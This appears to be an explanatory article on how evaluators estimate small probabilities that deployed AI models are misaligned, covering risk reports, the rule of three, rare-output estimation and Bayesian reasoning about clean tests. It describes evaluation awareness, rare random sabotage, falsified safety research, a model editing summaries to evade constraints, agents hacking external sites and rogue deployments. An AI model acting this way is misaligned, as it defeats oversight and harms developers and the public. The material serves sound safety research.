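# How evaluators reason about small probabilities that a deployed AI model is misaligned

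## What evaluators are asked to judge

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build large AI models for the public, and their own engineers use the same kind of model to write code and run experiments. A model is deployed when it is in real use, inside or outside the company. Since late 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published estimates of how likely a deployed model is to act against its intended aims and help cause a catastrophe. Outside organisations have checked those estimates and made some of their own. The estimates are mostly in words, usually "very low" or "low", and somebody then has to decide what to do about a risk of that size. An evaluator is anyone who makes such judgements, from a developer's safety staff to an outside forecaster.

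### What counts as misalignment

A model is misaligned if it acts, or has a tendency to act, on aims that its developer did not intend and would reject. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* similarly calls agents (models that work through tasks on their own) misaligned when they pursue goals that diverge from their operators' intentions.

An honest mistake, such as giving the wrong date because the model lacks the right one, does not count as misalignment, but lying about having run a check does. Evaluators have not always excluded honest mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the ways a model could cause catastrophic harm. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) left out both honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so the two assessments cover slightly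 different risks.

By August the company had a more exact definition, which the AI commentator Zvi (2026) quotes and discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It applies to a single computation in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave). This holds even if nobody can observe the computation. Zvi likes this definition but would count only unjustified violations, because breaking a rule is sometimes justified. He also passes on an objection from Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, that a careless model might launch many sub-agents or train a new model, and so produce misalignment without being misaligned itself.

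Evaluators of catastrophic risk judge only some kinds of misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) focuses on sabotage, meaning misaligned behaviour that poses new dangers as models become more capable. It sets aside problems such as hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact. In a later talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) added that sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users, clearly involves misalignment but needs different tests. A model can therefore get a low rating for sabotage even if it is misaligned in ways its users notice every day.

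### Who makes the judgement

The developer's own staff do most of the work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules, company experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. A risk report is a developer's published argument, with evidence, about how much catastrophic risk its models pose. The experts must state how much risk remains with safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

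A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bowman and colleagues avoided the term because it might imply that they had met a risk threshold set in advance, when they were only describing the level of risk they found. Bowman also avoided it because safety cases in other fields tend to rest on rigorous methods and decades of frequency statistics, and AI safety has neither yet.

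Outside reviewers judge the developer's argument. The best known is METR, a research nonprofit. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the claim that two Claude models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions contributing to a later catastrophe. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with a newer model, also assessed whether Anthropic's report contained enough information and whether its reasoning was careful enough. A reviewer can accept a report's conclusion and still find the argument for it weak.

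METR also made its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with access to internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. This is a narrower question than whether a catastrophe will follow. METR acknowledged limits on its independence. Any of the four companies could have left the exercise silently, and METR withheld some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stood by its conclusions. Barnes has also struggled to hire enough researchers for this work, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

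Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release. They report what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but developers have no obligation to act on the findings, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complains. The article responds to a case in which the UK institute could not properly check the final version of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse.

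Members of forecasting panels, who may be AI specialists or people with a good record of prediction, estimate the probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date. They usually work from public evidence and, unlike someone writing a risk report, must give a number.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company deploys a coding assistant that handles 10 million tasks a day. (The model and all its numbers are invented.) In 1 task out of 10,000, it lies about having run a check, which comes to about 1,000 lies a day. The share of a model's uses in which it does a specified bad thing, such as telling this kind of lie, is its behaviour rate. This rate is a frequency, so staff can estimate it by counting if they have enough transcripts and a dependable way of spotting the lies.

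A count of incidents does not give a rate. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that altered summaries of its own work to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 cases of summary editing. Turning 27 into a rate requires knowing in how many tasks the model could have done the same, and OpenAI warned that its reports did not show how often misalignment occurs. Even a rate doesn't show whether the misbehavior is concentrated in certain kinds of task. If the invented assistant lies in 1 out of 10,000 tasks overall, it might lie equally often in every kind of task, or it might lie in 1 out of 10 tasks of a kind that makes up a thousandth of its work, and never elsewhere.

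Now suppose that the company's evaluators also worry about a hidden disposition, a tendency to misbehave seriously that tests have not revealed. For example, the assistant might tamper with safety research if it got a good opportunity. After discussing the evidence, the evaluators settle on a probability of 1%. This number is a degree of belief. It expresses how confident they are that this one model has the disposition, not how often the assistant tampers. One way to understand it is as a bet, where a person whose degree of belief is 1% should regard odds of 99 to 1 against as fair. Two evaluators can read the same evidence and arrive at 1% and 5% without either having miscounted anything, and one decisive discovery could move both figures close to zero or close to certainty without any change in the model.

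The contrast is less clear for some kinds of misalignment. Bowman distinguishes a model with a lasting malign intention, which waits for a chance to act on it, from a model that in rare cases acts out of character because of something in the context. The rare failure has a frequency, perhaps one conversation in a billion, but nobody has sampled enough conversations to measure it, so evaluators hold a degree of belief about what that frequency is.

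The catastrophe probability is the probability that a model's misaligned actions contribute substantially to a catastrophic outcome. According to Anthropic, the model must at least attempt something harmful and succeed, so a hidden disposition alone is not enough. Anthropic says the likelihood depends on whether the model can reliably carry out complex technical work, how much of that work people review, and how closely anyone monitors it.

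For the invented assistant, say the evaluators reason as follows. If it has the disposition, there is a 1 in 5 chance that it gets enough access to act on it. Given access, there is a 1 in 10 chance that it has the skill to carry out the sabotage. Given the skill, there is a 1 in 10 chance that monitoring fails to stop it. And if the sabotage succeeds, there is a 1 in 20 chance that it contributes substantially to a catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the evaluators can multiply them:

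0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.000001

The probability of catastrophe by this route is therefore one in a million. That is a hundred times smaller than the rate of lying and ten thousand times smaller than the probability of the hidden disposition, although all three figures describe the same model at the same time. If the company gives the assistant full access and switches off the monitoring, the first and third probabilities after the 1% both rise to 100%, and the probability of catastrophe rises fifty-fold, to 1 in 20,000, even though the model has not changed.

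If the assistant began to lie more often, the evaluators would still have some reason to raise their 1% estimate, but no fixed rule converts a behaviour rate into a probability of catastrophe. Every factor in the multiplication is a degree of belief, so the product is too, even if it looks exact.

### Probability times severity

Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people and a 1-in-10 chance of killing 1,000 both have an expected harm of 100 deaths. This is why evaluators spend months on probabilities that would be too small to be worth estimating for an ordinary software fault.

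Anthropic explains why sabotage deserves priority by comparing its expected harm with that of a later global catastrophe. If sabotage by today's models made such a catastrophe 50% more likely, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe risk itself. In an invented example, if the probability of catastrophe rose from 2% to 3%, the increase would be half the original risk. This calculation assumes the sabotage happens, so an evaluator still has to multiply by the probability that it does.

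In its August report, as Zvi describes it, Anthropic split each category of misalignment risk into three factors:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Zvi agrees that the formula is true, since it follows from the definitions. He is less sure that it helps, because in practice he does not know how to add up the expected harm from individual computations.

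### Why the judgement is hard

Evaluators cannot estimate the probability of this kind of catastrophe from past frequency, as an aviation regulator can by dividing crashes by flights, because no AI model has yet caused one. There have been smaller incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to solve a test question. Evaluators have to judge how much such an incident should raise the probability they assign to catastrophe.

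The models also change faster than people can assess them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published its pilot report on the model at the end of October. Bowman recalls that the effort took about six months and required talking to hundreds of people. By then the company had newer models, which Bowman and colleagues could discuss only briefly. Releases are still frequent. *AI #195*, one issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Experience with an old model is evidence about its successor only to the extent that the two are alike. Anthropic gave its record with earlier models less weight when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases.

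Unlike a bridge, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, and this ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how it behaves. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests. In an extreme case, which Anthropic considers possible in principle, a misaligned model would avoid any action that might expose it, even for many months after release, and its record would look the same as a well-behaved model's. Similarly, Zvi notes that if misalignment appears only in particular contexts, the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it.

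Tests can also miss behaviour simply because they are short. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some behaviour emerges only over long tasks or repeated interactions.

### Alarm and complacency

An evaluator, or someone who acts on an evaluator's estimate, can be too alarmed or not alarmed enough. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI on the company's trouble with an internal model. Ball wrote that the solution was "neither alarmism nor complacency", and Zvi replied that the correct amount of alarm is not zero.

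Alarm is disproportionate when it exceeds what the evidence supports. Someone might conclude that disaster is close because the hypothetical assistant lies 1,000 times a day, or focus on how terrible a disaster would be and pay little attention to how unlikely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect. Complacent readers might round one in a million down to zero, or treat the 9,999 in 10,000 tasks without a lie as proof that the model is safe. A company can also become complacent and let its monitoring lapse after an uneventful year, even though the low estimate partly depended on that monitoring.

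Evaluators can seldom tell from the outcome whose estimate was right. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is one in a million or one in a hundred.

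## What tests without failures can show

Suppose a company tests its coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and catches no lies about having run a check. If the assistant really lies in 1 task out of 10,000, it had about a 90% chance of passing this test, so the clean result does little to rule out that rate. Evaluators can bound the rate of a behaviour more tightly by running more trials, but the probability that the model has a hidden disposition may hardly change however many they run.

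### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of a failure on one trial, and suppose the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances on another. The probability of one clean trial is 1 − p, so the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator wants to know the largest p that is still plausible after a clean record. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that would have given the clean record only a 5% chance:

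(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test, so it need not be 95%.

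An evaluator therefore needs about 3 million trials without a failure to claim that a behaviour's rate is below one in a million. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The invented assistant handles 3 million tasks in about seven hours, so the company can easily collect the trials, but checking every one of them for the bad behaviour is hard.

Even an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate allows an average of ten failures a day if the assistant handles 10 million tasks a day. A run of n trials without a failure is still consistent with an average of about three failures in the next n uses. To be 95% confident that the assistant will fail less than once a year on average, the company would need about three years of traffic without a failure.

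The arithmetic also assumes that evaluators recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The trials must also come from the same mix of tasks as real use. Running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each produces 3 million trials but samples only 1,000 prompts, so it reveals little about whether 1 prompt in 10,000 reliably sets off the behaviour.

### What aircraft engineers found

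Engineers who build flight-control software ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run, on average, for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

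They also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the results of earlier repairs. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

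AI developers can speed up testing by running thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing can work for some systems. If a system receives one input a month in real use and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing cover more than a million years of use. But Butler and Finelli added that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious obstacle to testing a coding assistant, whose work may take an expert hours to review.

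Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of real software. In one command and control system, a mean time to failure of 289 time units took 22 times that long to reach in testing, and a mean of 1,054 units took 70 times that long. They explained that faults causing frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

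They still considered very strict requirements meaningful. Even with a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many safety-critical systems. But they argued that nobody had a way to show that complex software met such a limit, even by combining tests with other kinds of evidence.

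Two of their warnings apply directly to AI models. Test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and a program that is reliable at one site may be much less reliable at another. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the program for a long time after each repair before they can trust it again. The same is true of retraining a model to remove a bad behaviour.

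### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test that records only whether a model misbehaved discards useful information. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the share of its answers that show the bad behaviour. Two queries may both get a refusal in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to predict the highest elicitation probability of any query in a much larger deployment.

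Their method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If an elicitation probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, then under fairly general conditions each tenfold increase in the number of queries should shrink the k of the riskiest query by about the same factor. In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁵, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻³. Between the two, k shrinks from 5 to 3, a factor of 0.6. It should therefore shrink to 1.8 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and to 1.08 for the riskiest of 100,000. That last query should produce the behaviour about 8% of the time, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

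Jones and colleagues do this with ten points instead of two. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, and extend the line to the size of the deployment.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get instructions from Claude models. They made predictions from a small sample and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the models and sample sizes they tried, 72% were, and the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all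 the scores.

For safety, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They also tended to drift upwards as they extended further ahead, a bias towards caution.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute, but a real user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate.

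Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a role, such as a medical or sales assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking, protected the model from shutdown or moved its data outside the company. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a model choosing between creating new policies and analysing existing ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, forecasts of the worst prompt's probability of producing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones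 and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does in a long task.

All of this assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, though they note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new purposes for it. Their largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model handles billions of queries. Above all, the method needs some sign of misbehavior in the test to extrapolate from. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger that never appears in the test, extrapolating from the ten highest scores won't reveal it.

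### Making rare outputs common

The forecasts depend on measuring small elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by brute force takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a few samples can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

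Their cheaper method is importance sampling, in which researchers sample from an altered process that produces the rare event more often and then correct for the alteration. First they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and take the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes, a technique called steering, makes harmful answers more common. They then sample answers from the steered model and give each harmful answer a weight:

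weight = probability of this answer from the original model ÷ probability of this answer from the steered model

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples, with harmless answers counting as zero. As a simplified example, suppose the steered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 samples, and each was 10,000 times less likely from the original model, so its weight is 0.0001. The estimate is 50 × 0.0001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. Without steering, 500 samples would almost certainly have contained no harmful answers, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.6%.

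Angell and colleagues report that the method matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used it to measure flattery and false statements in answers to harmless questions. It did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and helped most when the bad answers were rarest. However, the brute-force comparison used 10,000 samples per query, which is too few to confirm an estimate of one in a billion.

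A precise estimate for one query can also be a poor guide to a slightly different query. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none of them meant to trick a model. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording could therefore underestimate the risk from the other by a factor of about 200,000.

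Their partial remedy was to estimate the risk for many wordings and use the spread to predict the worst case among new ones. This worked when they split their own collection of 7,725 reworded queries at random, using 30% for the test and 70% to stand in for deployment. But a random split ensures that the two groups are alike, whereas real deployment queries may differ from the test queries.

Steering also has to make the model fail in the ways it would fail without steering. If the steered model almost never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, a modest sample will miss it and the estimate will probably be too low. The method needs access to the model's internal parameters and another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might do harm that the judge doesn't recognise. They tested only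 single questions and answers, not the long working sessions in which an AI agent could do the most damage.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

These methods build on earlier work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety theory. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a model would produce a particular word or word fragment when its inputs came from a precisely defined random source. They chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. To find the true values, they ran very small models on about 4 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

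One group of methods again used importance sampling, searching for inputs likely to cause the rare output. The other group recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to activity that would produce the rare output, without looking for an input that causes it. One method in this group split each internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turned 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best.

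Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second group because importance sampling needs to find at least one bad input, which may be impossible when failures are very rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, confirmed that for the rarest outputs, the input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate because it treated dependent parts as independent.

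Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might be six steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance given the one before. At every step, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the output, makes slightly altered copies and continues from those. It was usually more accurate than recombination when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because it mostly overestimated, so an evaluator worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer it. But these results come from small models producing single words, a very different case from an agent sabotaging research.

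The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why calculating probabilities from a model's workings might eventually help detect hidden dispositions. In one example, an alarm sounds only when 20 features of a proposed action are all too large at once. If each feature is too large 1% of the time and they vary independently, the alarm sounds with probability 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No test could measure a probability that small, but someone who understood the model's workings could calculate it. A deceptive model that behaves well whenever it detects a possible test would presumably make occasional mistakes. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour would therefore be higher than an honest model's, and even a quite rough estimate could distinguish the two.

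Assuming independence is risky, though, as the Center shows with a simple example. A network computes a value that looks like a coin flip, computes the same value again and checks whether the two agree. They always agree, but a method that doesn't track where the values came from would treat them as independent and estimate a 50% chance of agreement. Partly for this reason, the Center considers its own layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed. At the time, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

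Even a perfect calculation would not help if it used the wrong inputs. Suppose a deceptive model expects to meet one situation in the real world that would be a good opportunity to cause harm. If the testers don't know about that situation and can't recreate it, the probability they calculate will leave it out. The Center hopes to solve this by making estimates that use everything the model knows about its future inputs, but no method for doing so exists yet.

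A deceptive model might not need to recognise tests to pass them, because deployment usually lasts much longer than testing. Suppose the hypothetical assistant sabotages tasks at random, with a probability of 1 in 100 million per task. It has a 99% chance of completing a million test tasks without sabotaging any. In deployment, at 10 million tasks a day, it would sabotage one about every ten days.

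### When more trials do not help

With a random saboteur like that, more testing would eventually find the problem. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests. To see what a clean result is worth in that case, evaluators can use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence arrives:

probability of hidden disposition after a clean result = (prior × r) ÷ (prior × r + (1 − prior) × g)

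The prior is the probability that evaluators give, before the test, to the model having the hidden disposition. The pass rate, r, is the chance that a model with the disposition would get a clean result, and g is the chance that a model without it would. For simplicity, we assume g is 100%.

Suppose the evaluators start at 1%, as they did for the invented assistant. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment to 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.99), or about 0.1%, a tenth of what it was. If a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time, a clean result lowers it to 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.99), or about 0.9%, so the evaluators have learned almost nothing.

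| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% |
| 90% | 0.90% |
| 99% | 0.99% |

A bigger test without failures is stronger evidence against misalignment only if a misaligned model would be more likely to fail it. If such a model had an independent 10% chance of failing each test, its chance of passing 22 tests would be about 10%. But if it passes because it recognises tests, and all 22 look like tests, it will probably pass them all. Suppose evaluators think that 80% of misaligned models would recognise every test the evaluators can devise. The chance that a misaligned model passes every test then can't fall below 80%, so no number of tests without failures can lower the evaluators' estimated probability of misalignment from 1% to less than about 0.8%.

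A clean result can even be evidence that a model is misaligned. If honest models sometimes fail through clumsiness and pass only 80% of the time, while misaligned ones are careful and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of misalignment from 1% to about 1.1%. This case is probably unusual, but it shows why evaluators have to consider how often each kind of model would pass.

Clean tests don't settle disagreements about the prior either. An evaluator who started at 5% would end at about 0.5% with the more revealing test, which is still about five times the estimate of a colleague who started at 1% and saw the same result.

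### Evidence about the pass rate

The pass rates of 10% and 90% are illustrations, and choosing a realistic rate is much harder than the arithmetic. Evaluation awareness is one reason the rate might be high. Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested, or searching its written reasoning for suspicion, will miss any awareness it doesn't put into words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, therefore reports measurements of unverbalised awareness taken from the model's internal activity, as well as experiments that inhibit the internal representations of that awareness.

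Researchers suppress a model's internal representations of being tested to compare its behaviour with and without that awareness. If the model behaves worse without it, some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, and evaluators should raise their estimate of how often a misaligned model would pass. If nothing changes, that is reassuring as long as the researchers suppressed the right representations. They may have missed other internal signs of a test, or the intervention may have disturbed the model in an unrelated way.

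Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could intentionally take an action very rarely, a skill that a model would need to commit sabotage at random, rare moments. A model that can't do this reliably is more likely to be caught in a long test, so evidence that it lacks the skill lowers the estimated chance that it could pass using that strategy. Evaluators still have to consider that the model might be hiding the skill.

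Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially all available measures, but that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning. It also warned that its current methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. An early version of the model passed a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first, before Anthropic allowed wide internal use. Anthropic also reported problematic actions by early internal versions. A model can evidently pass a short review and still sometimes misbehave, though this is only one case and does not give a pass rate.

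Anthropic's August risk report claimed that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the company's alignment tests. Zvi thinks it could undermine them quite a lot, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Bayes' rule supports treating that case separately. Experiments on an ordinary model could find that awareness has little effect, because such a model may notice tests and still behave the same way. But the pass rate in the formula is for a model that has something to hide, which would have more reason to change its behavior when it notices a test.

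Researchers can study that kind of model by training one to have a hidden aim, giving it to auditors who don't know what the aim is, and counting how often the auditors find it. If they miss it in 3 audits out of 10, the estimated pass rate is 30%, and a 1% prior falls to about 0.3% after a clean audit. But with only ten audits, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the final probability could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to more than 0.6%.

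Applying such a result to a deployed model takes further judgement. A planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, because the special training can leave obvious traces and the auditors may already know there is something to look for. It could also be harder to find if the researchers trained the model to conceal it. Auditors with access to the training data or the model's internal activity may succeed where outsiders who can only talk to the model would fail. Evaluators should therefore apply a success rate to a real model only to the extent that the audit and the hidden aim are similar to those in the original test.

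### Weeks without a known incident

Once a company deploys a model, each week without a known incident works like another passed test. METR, for example, has put some weight on incident-free deployment. This evidence is useful because the tasks are real and the model may have less reason to suspect a test. But a misaligned model's pass rate now includes the weeks when it does something wrong and nobody notices, as well as the weeks when it does nothing wrong.

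Suppose that a misaligned version of the hypothetical assistant would have a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in any given week, and that staff would notice half of such incidents, so the chance of a known incident is 2.5% a week. Evaluators who initially put the probability of misalignment at 1% should lower it to about 0.8% after 10 weeks without a known incident, and to about 0.3% after a year. But if the model is waiting for a better opportunity, the year without a known incident provides almost no evidence that it is aligned. Giving it more access or more important work could change its behaviour at once, so its earlier record would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

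The pass rate also depends on the chance that nobody notices a failure, which is easy to underestimate. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). According to Zvi, the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Until then, anyone at Anthropic who asked whether the evaluations had caused an incident could have been told sincerely that none was on record.

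Zvi writes that models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, including the three hacking incidents. His summary is second-hand, though, and the figure might instead be the total number of runs that the reviewers examined. Either way, it is not the number of breaches. The three incidents, like OpenAI's 27 edited summaries, don't show how often the behaviour occurs.

The incidents are also uncertain evidence of misalignment. The company was testing hacking skills and had mistakenly left systems outside the test accessible, so a model might have attacked a real target without having any aim its developer would reject. The incidents are much better evidence about monitoring. Zvi notes that Anthropic's case for low risk relied partly on automated checks of logged transcripts, which were supposed to reveal serious misbehaviour, and he asks whether the company would really notice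 such misbehaviour.

For the invented assistant, the share of incidents that staff would notice makes a large difference. If they would notice only 1 in 50, a year in which they notice none lowers the evaluators' probability of misalignment from 1% to 0.95%. Searching the year's transcripts thoroughly enough to catch half the incidents, and still finding none, would lower it to about 0.3%.

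## How risk reports argue that misalignment risk is low

Whether staff would notice a model's misbehaviour is also a central question in Anthropic's risk reports. The reports combine test results, monitoring records and expert judgement into a single rating. In his talk, Bowman described the pilot report as the first work from a leading AI company that one could reasonably call a safety case for loss-of-control risk, although the report avoids the term. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in the pilot and raised its rating to "low" ten months later.

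### From "very low" to "low"

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating of sabotage or misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Company-wide report | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
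| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | "Low" in one copy of the system card, "very low" in a later copy |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Low |

As the models became much more capable over these months, Anthropic's reasons for its rating also changed. According to METR, the company made three general claims about Opus 4 for the pilot. The model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of what it had done on such tasks, even when asked to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic found these claims reassuring but not sufficient, so it also examined each route to a catastrophe separately.

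By February Anthropic relied less on the model's weakness. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 began with what earlier models and the training process would lead one to expect. It then turned to the alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour, and to reasons to think the model could not have undermined that assessment. The sabotage section of Anthropic's company-wide report has much the same structure. In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview carried more risk than its predecessors and admitted errors in its own processes, but still rated the risk "very low".

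In one copy of the June system card, Anthropic wrote that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low", but in a later copy it wrote "very low". The later wording is probably a correction, because the April rating was also "very low".

The August report described the situation as of 15 July 2026. The most capable model it covered was Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

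### Eight routes to a catastrophe

Anthropic is mainly worried about a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, and so makes a later disaster more likely. The model might, for example, falsify the results of safety research so that the company trusts a more dangerous successor.

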